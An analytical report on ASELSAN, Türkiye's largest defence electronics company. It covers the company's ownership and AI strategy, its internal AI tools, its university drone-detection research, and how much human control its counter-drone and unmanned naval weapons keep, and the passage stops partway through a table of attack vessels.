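# ASELSAN's artificial intelligence and autonomy: strategy, research, products and human control

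## The company and its stated AI strategy

ASELSAN is Türkiye's largest defence electronics company. It was founded on 14 November 1975, when the country wanted to depend less on foreign military equipment, and it first built secure radios for the Turkish Armed Forces. By the 1990s it also made electro-optics and command-and-control systems, and in the 2000s it added radar, air defence and electronic warfare (the jamming and deceiving of an enemy's radars and radios), according to a sponsored history that ASELSAN (2025) placed on the American site Defense One. According to ASELSAN's *Report of the Board of Directors* for 2024, the Turkish Armed Forces Foundation, which exists to support the military, held 74.2% of the shares at the end of that year, and the other 25.8% traded on the Istanbul stock exchange. The directors listed in the report include a deputy minister of defence and a vice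 president of the Presidency of Defence Industries, the state agency that buys weapons for the armed forces, so officials of ASELSAN's main customer sit on its board.

ASELSAN's 2025 revenue was 180.4 billion lira ($4.11 billion), according to Breaking Defense's *Turkey’s Aselsan sees over $4 billion in revenue*. In a statement on those results, carried by Polygon Journal, the company said it had more than 14,000 employees. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A half-year of growth* (2026) described it as Türkiye's most valuable firm. The Turkish military is its largest customer by orders and the one its mission statement puts first. Sales abroad are growing fast from a low base. Wall, in *Aselsan Nearly Doubles Exports*, put them at $958 million for 2025, about 23% of revenue. More than half of its 2025 exports went to NATO-aligned countries, chief executive Ahmet Akyol said in July 2026 in Anadolu Ajansı's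 *ASELSAN Genel Müdürü Akyol*.

### Autonomy and the operator

ASELSAN describes many of its newer products as "autonomous". Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a function, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing each step. The term applies more to individual functions than to whole machines, so a boat may steer itself but still need a person's decision before it fires.

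A gun that guards an airfield against small drones can have a human in the loop or on the loop. In both cases, its camera finds a drone, and its software follows the drone and aims the barrel. With a human in the loop, the gun cannot fire until an operator decides that it should. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while the operator watches and can stop it, so it still shoots if the operator looks away for five seconds.

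ASELSAN's term for a human in the loop is "man-in-the-loop". Akyol used it to describe the TOLUN-IIR glide bomb when he spoke to Hill in *Triple target* in October 2025. The bomb's two-way data link lets an operator change the target and pick the aim point in flight.

### Who is speaking

Most of the public record on ASELSAN's AI plans comes from Akyol, and a good part of it from articles in which the company was commercially involved. The publisher notes below the Defense One history that its editorial staff did not write it. Akyol signed the anniversary article by ASELSAN (2025) on the Defense News site. Shephard states at the start of *No single technology is enough*, a 2026 interview with him, that it made the piece in partnership with ASELSAN. Shephard's *A new philosophy of defence*, an interview from late 2025, has no such statement but appears among the site's "Industry Spotlights"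 and reads much the same. Hill's interview differs because a journalist chose the questions, but he printed Akyol's answers as given.

These articles are good evidence of what ASELSAN intends and what it wants buyers to think, but very weak evidence of what its systems achieve. Akyol's statement that AI gives a weapon faster response times shows that ASELSAN sells the weapon on speed. Published tests would be needed to show how fast it is or how often it mistakes a bird for a drone.

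Company filings are more reliable on money and ownership, because securities rules govern them. Independent trade reporters also help, though they take most of their numbers from company announcements. For example, *Aselsan cites IAMD sales as contributing to 45% order backlog increase* (Richardson, 2026) reported a 2% fall in operating profit for the first half of 2026 alongside the 25% rise in revenue.

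### The aselsaneXt programme

ASELSAN launched its corporate strategy programme, aselsaneXt, in 2024. Akyol told Shephard that it aims at best-in-class products, expansion through international partnerships and "game-changing technologies", and that the work rests on five pillars:

- aTalent covers investment in people.
- aFast streamlines internal processes.
- aTech develops future technologies along shared roadmaps.
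- aMass expands automation and AI-driven manufacturing.
- aBusiness builds up exports and global competitiveness.

Akyol mentioned AI in only one of these descriptions, that of aMass. He expects it to help production keep pace with demand for smart munitions, radar and electro-optics. ASELSAN's Defense News article also mentioned robotic "dark" factories, which run with few or no people inside. Neither statement distinguishes AI from ordinary automation, such as a robot that repeats one programmed movement.

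The reader has to infer AI's place in the other pillars from remarks made elsewhere. It fits aFast most easily, since ASELSAN reports using AI in finance, procurement and human resources. aTech would cover the AI that Akyol says the company now builds into its electronic warfare, sonar, air defence, guidance and electro-optic systems and its unmanned surface vessels. The AI specialists and staff tools described below probably belong to aTalent, at least in part. So may ASELSAN's collaboration with what it counts as more than 65 "academic leaders" through the ASELABS programme (spelled "ASELLABS" in its Defense News article). Under aBusiness, AI seems to be a product that ASELSAN sells rather than a tool it uses to make sales.

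The company also describes the scheme differently to different audiences. In an interview with Al Jundi, an Emirati military magazine, Akyol described three pillars of aselsaneXt (technology leadership, international expansion and responsible growth) and put AI under responsible growth, alongside sustainability rankings and a water efficiency certificate. The five names look more like labels for a broad effort than separate programmes with their own budgets.

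The clearest targets in aselsaneXt are for exports, and they have risen. In late 2025 Akyol's goal was to earn more than 30% of revenue abroad. By May 2026 the target was 40% by 2030, Defense News (2026) reported, compared with an actual share of 25% at that time and 11% when the programme began. ASELSAN's board report gives 14.3% for the whole of 2024, so the size of the increase depends on which starting figure is used.

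### Software-defined warfare

Akyol told Shephard that AI is the foundation of ASELSAN's "software-defined warfare approach". He did not define the term. It generally means that a weapon's value depends increasingly on its software, which engineers can rewrite in weeks, and less on its hardware, which takes years to replace. If an enemy introduces a new type of drone, the owner of a software-defined radar hopes to load an update that recognises it, whereas an older radar would have needed new hardware.

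Akyol's other statements fit that reading. He wrote in the Defense News article that the focus of warfare had shifted from the number of platforms (ships, tanks and aircraft) to capabilities, integration and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, and that ASELSAN had therefore moved from standalone products to networked, AI-driven ones. When speaking to Shephard, he stressed open architectures that can change as threats do. His main example both times was Steel Dome, the national air defence network. AI's tasks in such a network are sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one picture of each object, and what he calls "autonomous decision-making". He made this last claim to Hill and to Shephard in nearly identical sentences, both containing the phrase "faster response times", which suggests prepared text more than conversation.

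Akyol calls AI a "strategic cornerstone" rather than a supplementary capability, meaning that it shapes how ASELSAN conceives, develops and deploys its other technologies. On this view, AI is a component of the company's radars, sonars and jammers, and ASELSAN does not need to sell it as a separate product. In the 2026 Shephard interview, he justified this approach by arguing that cheap drones, swarms and loitering munitions now arrive too quickly and unpredictably for conventional man-in-the-loop systems to keep up. The argument is serious, but it also suits ASELSAN's commercial interests, because the company sells the faster systems.

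Taha Yücel, the deputy general manager for technology and strategy, made an economic case for the same emphasis at the TEKNOFEST technology festival in Şanlıurfa on 1 October 2026. He said that competing in chips and displays is not easy because they demand very large scale and heavy investment, while software offers openings. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN Genel Müdür Yardımcısı Yücel'den yapay zeka, siber güvenlik, kod geliştirme*, he said Türkiye could be competitive in AI, cybersecurity, coding and quantum technologies because it already has trained people. He also pointed to Ukraine, where cheap equipment has stopped expensive equipment, and argued that no strong country can resist such an advantage by classical methods.

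Yücel's argument assumes that capital is scarcer than engineers. A chip plant needs billions in capital before it sells anything, whereas a software team mostly needs engineers, and ASELSAN has thousands of them. The argument is weaker for AI than for most software, because training and running large models takes many advanced chips. ASELSAN is also still investing in hardware. It named microelectronics as one of its investment fields when it reported its results for the first nine months of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Aselsan's order backlog tops $30 billion* (2026). Yücel's claim is best read as being about where Türkiye can win customers, and it leaves open how far the country can do without foreign chips.

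### AI in the company's own work

ASELSAN also uses AI internally. Akyol told Hill about HEZARFEN (Turkish for "polymath"), a company-wide generative AI platform that he counted as part of ASELSAN's "sovereign AI infrastructure". Engineers develop software with AI tools in MODEL SUITE and Custom Marketplace, and departments can build assistants for their own workflows with a suite of large language models. "Sovereign" suggests systems under national control. The most important detail for judging that claim is whether ASELSAN trained the underlying models itself or adapted models released by others, which Akyol did not tell Hill.

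In its statement on the 2025 results, ASELSAN said it had set up one of Türkiye's largest data centres within the company, but did not give its capacity. Polygon Journal's *AI boosts efficiency at ASELSAN* reports that the aselsaneXt programme has placed AI specialists in seven "key operational areas", with more to come. The article does not name the seven areas.

ASELSAN has put three different numbers on the benefit.

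| Amount | Date and occasion | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Over $25 million a year | October 2025, Akyol to Hill; repeated to Shephard in late 2025 | "Digitalisation and AI integration" in business processes. To Hill, Akyol added a 1.6% rise in revenue per employee |
| $35 million | AI Tomorrow Summit 2025, in Polygon Journal | Estimated efficiency gain from AI applications over the past year, with 650,000 hours of labour saved and a 5% better "productivity ratio" |
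| $39 million a year | Statement on the 2025 results, in Polygon Journal | Savings from AI in processes that include finance, procurement and human resources |

These figures are not directly comparable, so they do not establish a rising trend. The $25 million includes digitalisation in general, which could mean replacing paper forms. The $35 million is an estimated efficiency gain, so it may count the value of hours that staff then spent on other work, which would not reduce the company's costs. The $39 million is described as savings from AI alone, but the word "including" leaves its scope open. The periods probably overlap, so adding the amounts together would count some gains twice. ASELSAN did not publish a baseline, a method or the cost of the AI itself for any of the figures.

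Spread over the roughly 13,000 people ASELSAN employed in late 2025, 650,000 hours is about 50 hours each, a little more than one working week. That is between 2% and 3% of a normal working year, so the 5% productivity gain must be based on something besides the hours, or on a different definition. If the hours account for the whole $35 million, ASELSAN valued each at about $54. Even the $39 million is just under 1% of 2025 revenue. Savings of that size are plausible for a company that has given its staff language-model tools, and they are small compared with its research spending.

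### Research spending

ASELSAN spent $1.36 billion on research and development in 2025, 40% more than the year before. That is 33% of its $4.11 billion revenue, a very high share for a manufacturer. But the company funded only $250 million of its research spending from its own resources, about 6% of revenue and 18% of the research total. This explains why Akyol told Al Jundi that ASELSAN invests "nearly 250 million dollars annually" in research, while its results show more than five times as much. The percentages of revenue are approximate because the dollar revenue figure implies a rate of about 44 lira to the dollar, and ASELSAN may have converted its research spending at a different rate.

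The remaining $1.11 billion came from outside the company. Most of it presumably came from customers, because defence ministries commonly pay for development as part of a contract, and ASELSAN's board report names contract payments and profits as its most substantial source of funds. If so, the Turkish state has a large say in what the company researches, including AI.

How much of the money goes to AI is unknown. In the research section of its board report for 2024, ASELSAN lists 11 research and development centres and 8,002 staff and details its tax incentives and publicly supported projects, but gives no separate figure for AI. The company spent $1.3 billion on research in the first nine months of 2026. Hürriyet Daily News listed the focus areas as satellite technology, quantum computing, underwater systems and microelectronics, but not AI. This may be because the company treats AI as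 part of everything else, but without a separate figure, outsiders cannot check the "cornerstone" claim against a budget.

Some of ASELSAN's reported sales are labelled as AI. Reuters' *Aselsan Signs Deal Worth $44.0 Mln With Turkey's Defense Industries Secretariat* (2025) reported a contract with the state procurement agency for AI security systems. Its value is less than 0.5% of the $9.6 billion in new orders that ASELSAN took in 2025. In Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN'ın 9 aylık cirosu 151,5 milyar lira oldu*, ASELSAN named AI-supported urban security among its main sources of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 but gave no amount. TRT Haber's *ASELSAN'ın yapay zeka destekli güvenlik sistemleri 81 ilde kullanımda* reported that police use the company's AI-supported city security system in all 81 Turkish provinces.

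## Research units, university laboratories and image processing

ASELSAN employs its own AI researchers and also pays universities for research. The university work is easier to follow because academics list their contracts and publish their results. The company's own research units are known mostly from authors' addresses on papers and signatures on agreements.

### The research centre and the business sectors

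*Self-training Guided Adversarial Domain Adaptation For Thermal Imagery* (Akkaya, Altinel and Halici, 2021) gives "Research Center, Aselsan Inc." as the address of two of its three authors. Labelled colour photographs are plentiful, but labelled thermal images are scarce. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on a large public set of colour photographs and adapted it to thermal images, without needing a colour and a thermal picture of the same scene. Their method trains the network to represent both kinds of image so similarly that a second network cannot tell them apart. The first network then labels the thermal images itself and trains on its own labels. They reported better results than earlier methods of this type. The method would let a maker of thermal cameras label less footage by hand.

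*Türkiye harnesses AI to power defense industry* (Sırt, 2025), a newspaper article, reports that the centre also works on language processing and decision-making but names no projects. The centre's present formal name and its place in the company are unclear. "Research center" could mean one unit or all of the company's research. ASELSAN told an interviewer for GBP's *SAHA EXPO 2024* (2024) that it had nine research and development centres with over 6,700 employees. Both figures are lower than those in its board report for the end of that year.

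Some university contracts name "ASELSAN ArGe" as the customer (ArGe is the Turkish abbreviation for research and development), while others name one of the company's business sectors: UGES (transport, security, energy and health systems), SST (defence systems) or REHİS (radar and electronic warfare). ASELSAN therefore had a research unit that bought outside work separately from the sectors. This unit was probably the Research Center or its parent.

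### Contracts with METU

The Center for Image Analysis (OGAM) at Middle East Technical University (METU) in Ankara lists eight contracts with ASELSAN that began between 2015 and 2021.

| Contract | Period | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 1, 2 and 3 | April 2015 to December 2017, with short gaps | ASELSAN ArGe |
| Radar Signals Detection and Parameter Measurement | September 2016 to September 2019 | ASELSAN REHİS |
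| Cognitive Camera | March 2018 to September 2019 | ASELSAN UGES |
| Video Target Detection Algorithm Development | July to December 2019 | ASELSAN SST |
| Mini/Micro Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection Algorithm Development, Phase 3 | December 2020 to December 2021 | ASELSAN SST |
| Cognitive Camera, Phase 2 | January to December 2021 | Presidency of Defence Industries and ASELSAN |

The research unit paid for the general deep-learning work, and the sectors paid for most of the more specific projects that followed. ASELSAN appears to have learned the technique and then tried it on its own problems, though eight contracts are weak evidence of a pattern. OGAM does not give the contracts' value or describe their results. Aydın Alatan, Kutalmış Gökalp İnce and Aybora Köksal were the only staff on the third phase of the drone project. They had also staffed the video target project in 2019, which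 may have been an earlier phase of the same work under another name.

The METU group worked for other defence companies as well as ASELSAN. It worked on visual analysis for smart munitions for Roketsan, the Turkish missile maker, and it also worked for the defence software company Havelsan.

### The Academy and the joint laboratories

ASELSAN Academy lets employees take graduate degrees without leaving the company's campus. Hacettepe University joined METU, Istanbul Technical University (ITU), Gazi University and Gebze Technical University as the fifth partner in November 2024. At that point the programme had 435 graduates, 426 with master's degrees and nine with doctorates, according to Gebze Technical University's *7th ASELSAN Academy Workshop and Procotol Signing Ceremony Held* (2024). By April 2026 it had 556 graduates and another 1,001 employees enrolled, C4Defence reported. Nine people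 earned doctorates in the 2024–25 academic year, as many as the programme had produced up to November 2024.

The Academy still accounts for a minority of the company's advanced degrees. In September 2025 ASELSAN reported that it had over 7,000 engineers and that the share with postgraduate degrees was 40%. If that share refers to the engineers, about 2,800 of them have such degrees, and at least four-fifths of that group must have studied outside the Academy. *Türkiye ramps up AI talent investments with defense sector at forefront* (Sırt, 2024) reports that Tom Hurd, head of the talent-tracking firm Zeki Research, singled out ASELSAN's investment in AI at a Siemens conference, but it gives no figure for that investment. To attract students, the company also ran the "AI in Aviation" contest at the TEKNOFEST festival in September 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN, Güneydoğu TEKNOFEST'in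 Diyarbakır ayağında ilkleri yaşatıyor*.

The ASELABS programme puts company engineers, academics and students in the same laboratory. ASELSAN opened six of these in April 2026, and C4Defence, drawing on company material, listed them:

- METU has laboratories for communication and sensing, for optomechanical and photonic materials, and for miniature inertial sensors, which measure motion.
- ITU has one for radio-frequency and microwave materials and one for "Underwater, Surface, and Autonomy Technologies".
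- Hacettepe has the Artificial Intelligence Technologies Laboratory.

Only the Hacettepe laboratory and ITU's second laboratory have AI or autonomy in their names. Akyol put the investment in ASELABS so far at $30 million, about 2% of what ASELSAN spent on research in 2025.

Hacettepe and ASELSAN agreed in 2025 to set up the AI laboratory and signed contracts for three projects there on 5 February 2026. Hacettepe University's *Hacettepe strengthens its leading position in artificial intelligence technologies* quotes Alaattin Dökmen, the president of ASELSAN's UGES sector, who said the aim was to make the company's systems "even smarter and more effective". He added that the two sides had planned one laboratory and ended up with two. The head of Hacettepe Teknokent, the university's technology park, signed for Hacettepe. Dökmen signed for ASELSAN, so a business sector, and not only a central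 research unit, is leading this work.

Neither Hacettepe University's announcement nor its AI department's *Research and Academic Areas* names the three projects. *Research and Academic Areas* describes the partnership only as applied research and joint technology development. The projects could concern anything from city cameras to hospital equipment, since UGES covers both.

### How a neural network finds a small drone

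The METU group's papers are far more specific and deal with drone detection. Aker and Kalkan (2017), in *Using Deep Networks for Drone Detection*, defined this task as finding the smallest rectangle that encloses a drone in a video. They described their study as the first to use only a convolutional neural network for it. Such a network passes small filters over an image and learns from labelled examples which patterns matter.

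Koksal, Ince and Alatan (2020), in *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*, used a popular detector of this kind, with funding from ASELSAN. It works in four steps:

1. The network divides a video frame into a grid of cells. It does this at three scales, so that it can handle both small and large objects.
2. For every cell it proposes three boxes. Each box comes with six numbers: a score for whether it contains any object, a probability that the object is a drone, and four numbers for position and size. That makes 18 numbers per cell.
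3. The software throws out boxes whose object score falls below a threshold, such as 0.5. Where several boxes cover the same drone, it keeps the best one.
4. The network starts afresh on the next frame. To turn separate boxes into a track, a second program can predict where the drone should appear next from its position and speed, then correct the prediction with the new box.

Koksal and colleagues tested the first three steps and recommended the tracking program as an improvement. Because the detector starts afresh each time, one bad box does not throw off the boxes that follow. But the detector also ignores motion, which is often the best clue to what a speck in the sky is.

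The task is harder at a distance because the drone fills fewer pixels. For example, a camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a ten-degree horizontal field of view covers about 175 metres of sky at one kilometre, so a drone 35 centimetres across fills little more than one pixel. At 100 metres it fills about 13. A zoom lens enlarges the drone but covers less sky. The drones in the METU group's test videos averaged about 50 pixels in width, which made them much easier targets than drones at long range.

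Small errors in position also matter more when the target is small. Researchers usually score a predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover, and they count a hit if the result is above 0.5. A box 50 pixels square that is off by two pixels both horizontally and vertically scores 0.85, while a box 10 pixels square with the same error scores 0.47 and counts as a miss.

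Distant birds are hard to tell from distant drones because both can appear as a few pixels moving across the sky, with no visible wings or rotors. Aker and Kalkan came third on one measure in the Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge, a research contest on this problem. The METU group's later papers report the number of false alarms but not how many were birds.

### What bad labels do

Koksal and colleagues used 100 thermal videos from a public contest, 70% for training and 30% for checking the results. With the contest's own labels, their detector found the drone in 97.5% of cases and gave 2.4 false alarms a minute, or 144 an hour for one camera. Requiring a detection in several consecutive frames before raising an alarm would remove some of them.

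The researchers then deliberately corrupted the training labels and retrained the network each time. They measured the hit rate at the usual threshold of 0.5, and again after adjusting the threshold to bring false alarms back to 2.4 a minute.

| Damage to the training labels | Hit rate at the usual threshold | Hit rate at 2.4 false alarms a minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| False boxes added at random to 25% of frames | 97.8% | 94.1% |
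| Labels missing from 25% of frames, at random | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| Labels missing from 25% of frames, in unbroken runs | 83.2% | 90.8% |
| Labels missing from 50% of frames, in unbroken runs | 34.7% | 56.0% |
| Boxes shifted, typically by 10% of the drone's size | 29.9% | 87.8% |

Shifted boxes mainly made the network less confident, so a lower confidence threshold recovered most of the lost performance. Long runs of missing labels did more lasting harm. If a person or a labelling program loses the drone whenever it passes in front of trees, the network never learns what a drone looks like there and even learns to treat it as background.

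The contest's labels had real errors too. Koksal and colleagues wrote a program to correct them, and human reviewers preferred its version in 66 of the 100 videos. With corrected labels for both training and checking, the hit rate rose to 98.8%. On those 66 videos, a tracker that was right in every frame would have scored only 86.4% against the original labels. A detection rate in a sales brochure likewise depends on the quality of labels that the buyer never sees. ASELSAN also partly funded *Semi-Automatic Annotation For Visual Object Tracking* (2021), a METU study of faster ways to label video.

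### Training on the hard frames

Most of any frame is empty sky, so a detector trains mainly on easy examples. Köksal, Tuzcuoğlu and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Hard Example Mining Approach for Single Shot Object Detectors*, tried to focus training on the examples the detector gets wrong. ASELSAN also funded this study, and one of its engineers, Yoldaş Ataseven, was a co-author.

During training, a network receives a penalty for each answer. If it gives the right answer a probability of *p*, the standard penalty is −log(*p*), which is small when *p* is close to 1. The team used a variant called focal loss, which multiplies this penalty by (1 − *p*)^1.5 and a constant. Before the constant is applied, an easy case with *p* = 0.9 keeps about 3% of its penalty and a hard case with *p* = 0.1 keeps about 85%.

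Unmodified focal loss made the detector worse. Precision, the share of reported drones that are real, fell from 98.0% to 93.6%. The penalties for missing an object had become so small that training focused mostly on the position of the boxes. The researchers multiplied those penalties by 30 to restore the balance. They also kept only the 35% of cells with the highest penalties.

With both changes, recall (the share of real drones that the detector finds) rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, and precision rose slightly to 98.3%. On the 1,517 test frames, the new version found the drone in 83 frames where the standard one missed it, while the reverse happened in nine. Mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds, rose from 90.4% to 93.5%. Dropping the easy cells alone gave 93.2%, so focal loss added only 0.3 points. On a stricter measure that rewards tighter boxes, dropping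 the easy cells alone scored 57.3%, compared with 56.1% for both changes together.

These results are dated, since they come from small, fast detectors of 2018 to 2021. They also rely on one contest's videos, and a detector that does well on one set of footage can do badly on another. In November 2026, *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* was still comparing datasets to find out what holds thermal detection back. Two of the METU researchers, Köksal and Alatan, have meanwhile taken up satellite images. In *SAMChat* (2025), they built a small language model that can also interpret such images, and they followed it with another compact model in *TinyRS-R1* (2025). These papers show where METU's expertise is heading, but they are not evidence that ASELSAN is working on the same thing.

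### From research to products

ASELSAN sells ASELFLIR cameras and counter-drone systems that need this kind of software, and its SST sector paid for METU's drone detection research. The public record does not show whether the products use METU's methods. The METU papers acknowledge ASELSAN's funding but do not name a product. The team also put its 2022 training code online, where competitors can use it. ASELSAN may have adopted the method, replaced it with something newer, or used the project mainly to train people it could later hire.

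The undated article *Aselsan achieves real-time resolution enhancement based on deep learning* describes a prototype in which ASELSAN connected a camera to a graphics card running a neural network. The network raised the picture's resolution fourfold in real time, and the card used only 15 watts, little enough for a vehicle or a small aircraft. The method works on television and thermal images and can also enlarge them by a factor of two or eight. ASELSAN says it sharpened outlines and made unreadable text readable.

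Networks of this kind typically learn from pairs of low- and high-resolution images, then fill in detail that a low-resolution image probably lost. This can help a person read a sign, but it is riskier for deciding whether five pixels show a bird or a drone, because the network may add a convincing rotor that was never there. The article does not give an error rate, frame rate or starting resolution, or name a camera that uses the method.

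## What AI does in the company's air defences and unmanned vessels

ASELSAN uses the words "AI-supported", "automatic" and "autonomous" for very different functions. Some of its software marks objects in an image for a person to look at, while other software chooses the weapon. In an underwater vehicle, software may have to steer for hours while nobody can contact it.

### Cameras

The ASELFLIR-600 is a 25-inch (64 cm) camera turret that large high-altitude drones and heavy attack helicopters would use to search for targets and aim at them. ASELSAN is still developing it under a government contract, according to *Communication, Electronics and Information Systems Projects*, a page from the Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB). The page covers stabilisation, surveillance and targeting but does not mention AI. Akyol lists electro-optics among the fields where ASELSAN now builds in AI, so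 the turret probably has some AI functions or will get them.

The company has been more specific about the camera on SMASH 300, a remotely operated naval gun. AI lets the camera detect and track several targets at once, classify objects and adapt as targets change size, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN’ın denizlerdeki yeni avcısı sahaya çıktı*. Adapting to size matters because a drone fills more of the picture as it approaches, and software tuned to very small objects could lose track of it. ASELSAN's ODAKAN surveillance camera also has automatic detection and tracking, according to *ASELSAN Live Counter Drone Demonstration* (2026), an article by the trade-fair organiser Milipol.

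If the AI in ASELFLIR-600 is the same kind, it would save the operator from searching a wide scene by eye. A mistake would do little harm as long as the operator checked the picture before acting on it.

### Steel Dome and HAKİM

Akyol described Steel Dome to Shephard as three layers: sensors, command and control (C2), and effectors. C2 is the software and people that combine sensor reports and decide which weapon responds. An effector is anything that acts on a target, including a jammer. Turkish coverage also uses "layer" to mean altitude. By altitude, KORKUT guns cover the lowest layer, HİSAR missiles the middle and SİPER missiles the top, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN'a yaklaşık 1,5 milyar avroluk hava savunma görevi*.

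HAKİM is the C2 system that coordinates the rest, and Akyol calls it an AI-supported "brain". Two accounts of Steel Dome describe AI's responsibility quite differently. Anadolu Ajansı reports that the network builds one picture of the sky, sends it to operations centres in real time and presents it to decision-makers with AI support. Akyol told Shephard that the architecture can also evaluate threats automatically and assign the best response, but in the same interview he described operators selecting the response. Both statements would be true if the software proposes a weapon and an operator accepts or changes it, but Akyol did not describe such a step.

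Computers are well suited to assigning weapons to targets. Ten drones and four weapons allow more than a million pairings (4 to the power of 10), and the best one changes as the drones move. This task does not necessarily require AI in the modern sense. Since the 1980s, warships have had software that ranks threats and matches weapons to them using rules that engineers wrote by hand. It is unclear from ASELSAN's label whether HAKİM learned its priorities from data or follows hand-written rules.

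### DRONEDEF

DRONEDEF is the part of Steel Dome that deals with small drones at very low altitude. ASELSAN states that its detection range is 10 km. One command centre controls all its parts. The system can guard a fixed site or travel with a convoy.

The ranges in the table come mainly from Army Recognition's *Türkiye Unveils ASELSAN DRONEDEF Counter Drone System* (2026). The figure for the stronger laser is from EDR Magazine's *Saha Expo 2026* (2026).

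| Effector | How it stops a drone | Reported reach | Claimed role of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| İHTAR | Jams radio control, video links and satellite navigation | No figure | "AI-powered" threat assessment |
| EJDERHA | Disrupts or disables electronics with microwaves | About 1,000 m in a company test | "Fully autonomous" in its 2026 version |
| GÖKBERK | Burns the drone with a laser | 1 to 1.5 km at 5 kW, up to 2 km at 10 kW | Tracks the target after assignment |
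| KORKUT 100/25 | Fires 25 mm shells that burst near the drone | 1 to 1.2 km | Automatic tracking |
| GÖKALP | Intercepts the drone with another drone | No figure | "Automatic" interception with "smart tracking" |

According to Unmanned Airspace's *Aselsan updates Ejderha and Gökberk C-UAS systems* (2026), ASELSAN said that its EJDERHA weapon had become a "fully autonomous, stand-alone system", and the new version has its own radar. EDR Magazine notes that the previous version worked with İHTAR. "Autonomous" here may mostly mean that EJDERHA no longer needs another system's sensors, rather than that it chooses its own targets.

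GÖKALP is the clearer case of a weapon that carries out a function by itself. Akyol credited it with "automatic drone-against-drone interception" in a company statement published by Joint Forces News (2026). One reason to automate the chase is that steering one fast drone into another by hand is difficult. It is unclear from Akyol's phrase who chooses the drone to chase.

The laser also needs automation that few people would object to, because no one could hold the beam steadily enough on a moving drone by hand. EDR Magazine puts its tracking accuracy at under 10 microradians, which is less than one centimetre at one kilometre.

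Time is also the main argument for automating the choice of weapon. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes five minutes to get from 10 km to 1 km, which is easily enough time for an operator to deal with one drone. It covers the last kilometre in 33 seconds. If 20 drones arrive together and the laser needs five seconds for each, it can stop only six of them in that last kilometre. The KORKUT gun has 200 rounds ready and fires about 600 a minute, so it can shoot continuously for 20 seconds before it needs more. An operator or a computer therefore has to divide the drones among the weapons well before they reach the last kilometre.

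### The demonstration near Ankara

ASELSAN showed part of this chain to journalists and foreign delegations over two days in June 2026. The company's account of the event, which Al Defaiya published as *ASELSAN Showcases Integrated Counter-UAV Capabilities in Live Demonstration* (2026), covers five drones in three scenarios.

The first scenario shows the whole chain:

1. Two drones approached in formation, each controlled through a fibre-optic cable that it unrolled behind it.
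2. The AURA 200-G radar and İHTAR detected, tracked and classified them. ASELSAN does not attribute the radar's classification to AI. Radars can often tell a drone from a bird without it, because spinning rotors change the frequency of the echo in a regular pattern.
3. The Drone Defense Operation Center assessed the threats "automatically" and assigned them to EJDERHA. ASELSAN also credits İHTAR with "AI-powered threat assessment", and how the two divide that work is unclear.
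4. EJDERHA disabled both drones with microwaves.

The choice of weapon made sense because a jammer drowns out radio signals, and a drone on a cable does not use any for control. In the second scenario, two radio-controlled drones came from different directions and İHTAR jammed them. In the third, the command system assigned a single cable-controlled drone to GÖKBERK, which tracked and destroyed it with the laser. ASELSAN used the word "automatically" only for the first scenario and did not mention an operator's action in any of them, though operators may well have approved every shot.

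Akyol told Shephard that the event featured the KORKUT 25 and ŞAHİN airburst guns, but none of the three scenarios in the company's account includes a gun firing. The guns may have been on display, or they may have been fired outside those scenarios.

The system stopped all five drones, which is good evidence that its parts can work together at a time and place the company chooses, but weak evidence that it is reliable. ASELSAN picked the targets, and a system that succeeds only 55% of the time would still stop all five in about one of every 20 such demonstrations. The demonstration also provides no evidence on the hardest part of classification, because ASELSAN described no bird, friendly drone or airliner that the system had to leave alone, and software that called every moving object a threat would have done just as well.

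The company held the event at its own test centre at Gölbek, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN'ın İHA karşıtı sistemleri hedefleri başarıyla imha etti*. It returned there in November for a bigger trial of EJDERHA, its microwave weapon. EJDERHA first disabled two cable-controlled drones from about 1,000 metres, then 51 drones at once, one for each year since ASELSAN's founding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN'ın EJDERHA sistemi 51 dronu saniyeler içinde etkisiz hale getirdi*. This result is more impressive because a gun or laser must hit its targets one by one, but it provides little evidence about the AI that identifies targets.

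According to Army Recognition analyst Evan Lerouvillois, bad weather weakens lasers, jamming fails against drones guided by cable or flying autonomously, guns have a short range, and microwave weapons can interfere with friendly electronics. He considered DRONEDEF's strongest feature to be its ability to match the weapon to the threat. The software that makes this match is the part of the system outsiders know least about, and if he is right, it matters more than any single weapon.

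### From Marlin to TUFAN

ASELSAN's first unmanned boats were designed to return from their missions. Akyol told Defense News that the company's newest one is based on two earlier boats, Marlin and Albatros. ASELSAN and Marlin's builder, the Sefine shipyard, started work on two 15-metre prototypes, one to fight ships and the other to hunt submarines. Yaylali's *Sefine Shipyard teams up with Aselsan on new USV development* gives their expected range as 600 nautical miles (1,100 km) and their endurance as 80 hours. ASELSAN was responsible for the autonomy, communications, cameras and remotely controlled guns.

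The company's first underwater vehicle, DERİNGÖZ, is a survey vehicle that uses sonar and a camera to look for mines and inspect the seabed. It comes in versions for depths of 300 and 600 metres. The deeper version runs for eight hours, or 24 with two extra batteries, at a normal speed of three knots, according to Peruzzi (2025), in *UDT 2025*. At that speed it can cover 24 nautical miles, or 72 with the extra batteries. If its software misjudges a rock on the seabed, the usual result is a second inspection.

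In May 2026 ASELSAN unveiled three one-way attack vehicles, unmanned craft that carry a warhead and destroy themselves when they strike. KILIÇ 10 and KILIÇ 200 travel underwater, and TUFAN travels on the surface. The figures below are ASELSAN's, as reported in *SAHA 2026* (Yaylali, 2026) and *TUFAN Kamikaze USV Launched at TEKNOFEST Mavi Vatan 2026* (Ozberk, 2026).

| | KILIÇ 10 | KILIÇ 200 | TUFAN |
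|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.2 m long, 28 cm in diameter | 3.5 m long, 32.4 cm in diameter | 8.1 m long |
| Range | 10 nautical miles (19 km) | 100 nautical miles (185 km), or 200 with an extra battery | 200 nautical miles (370 km) at 35 knots |
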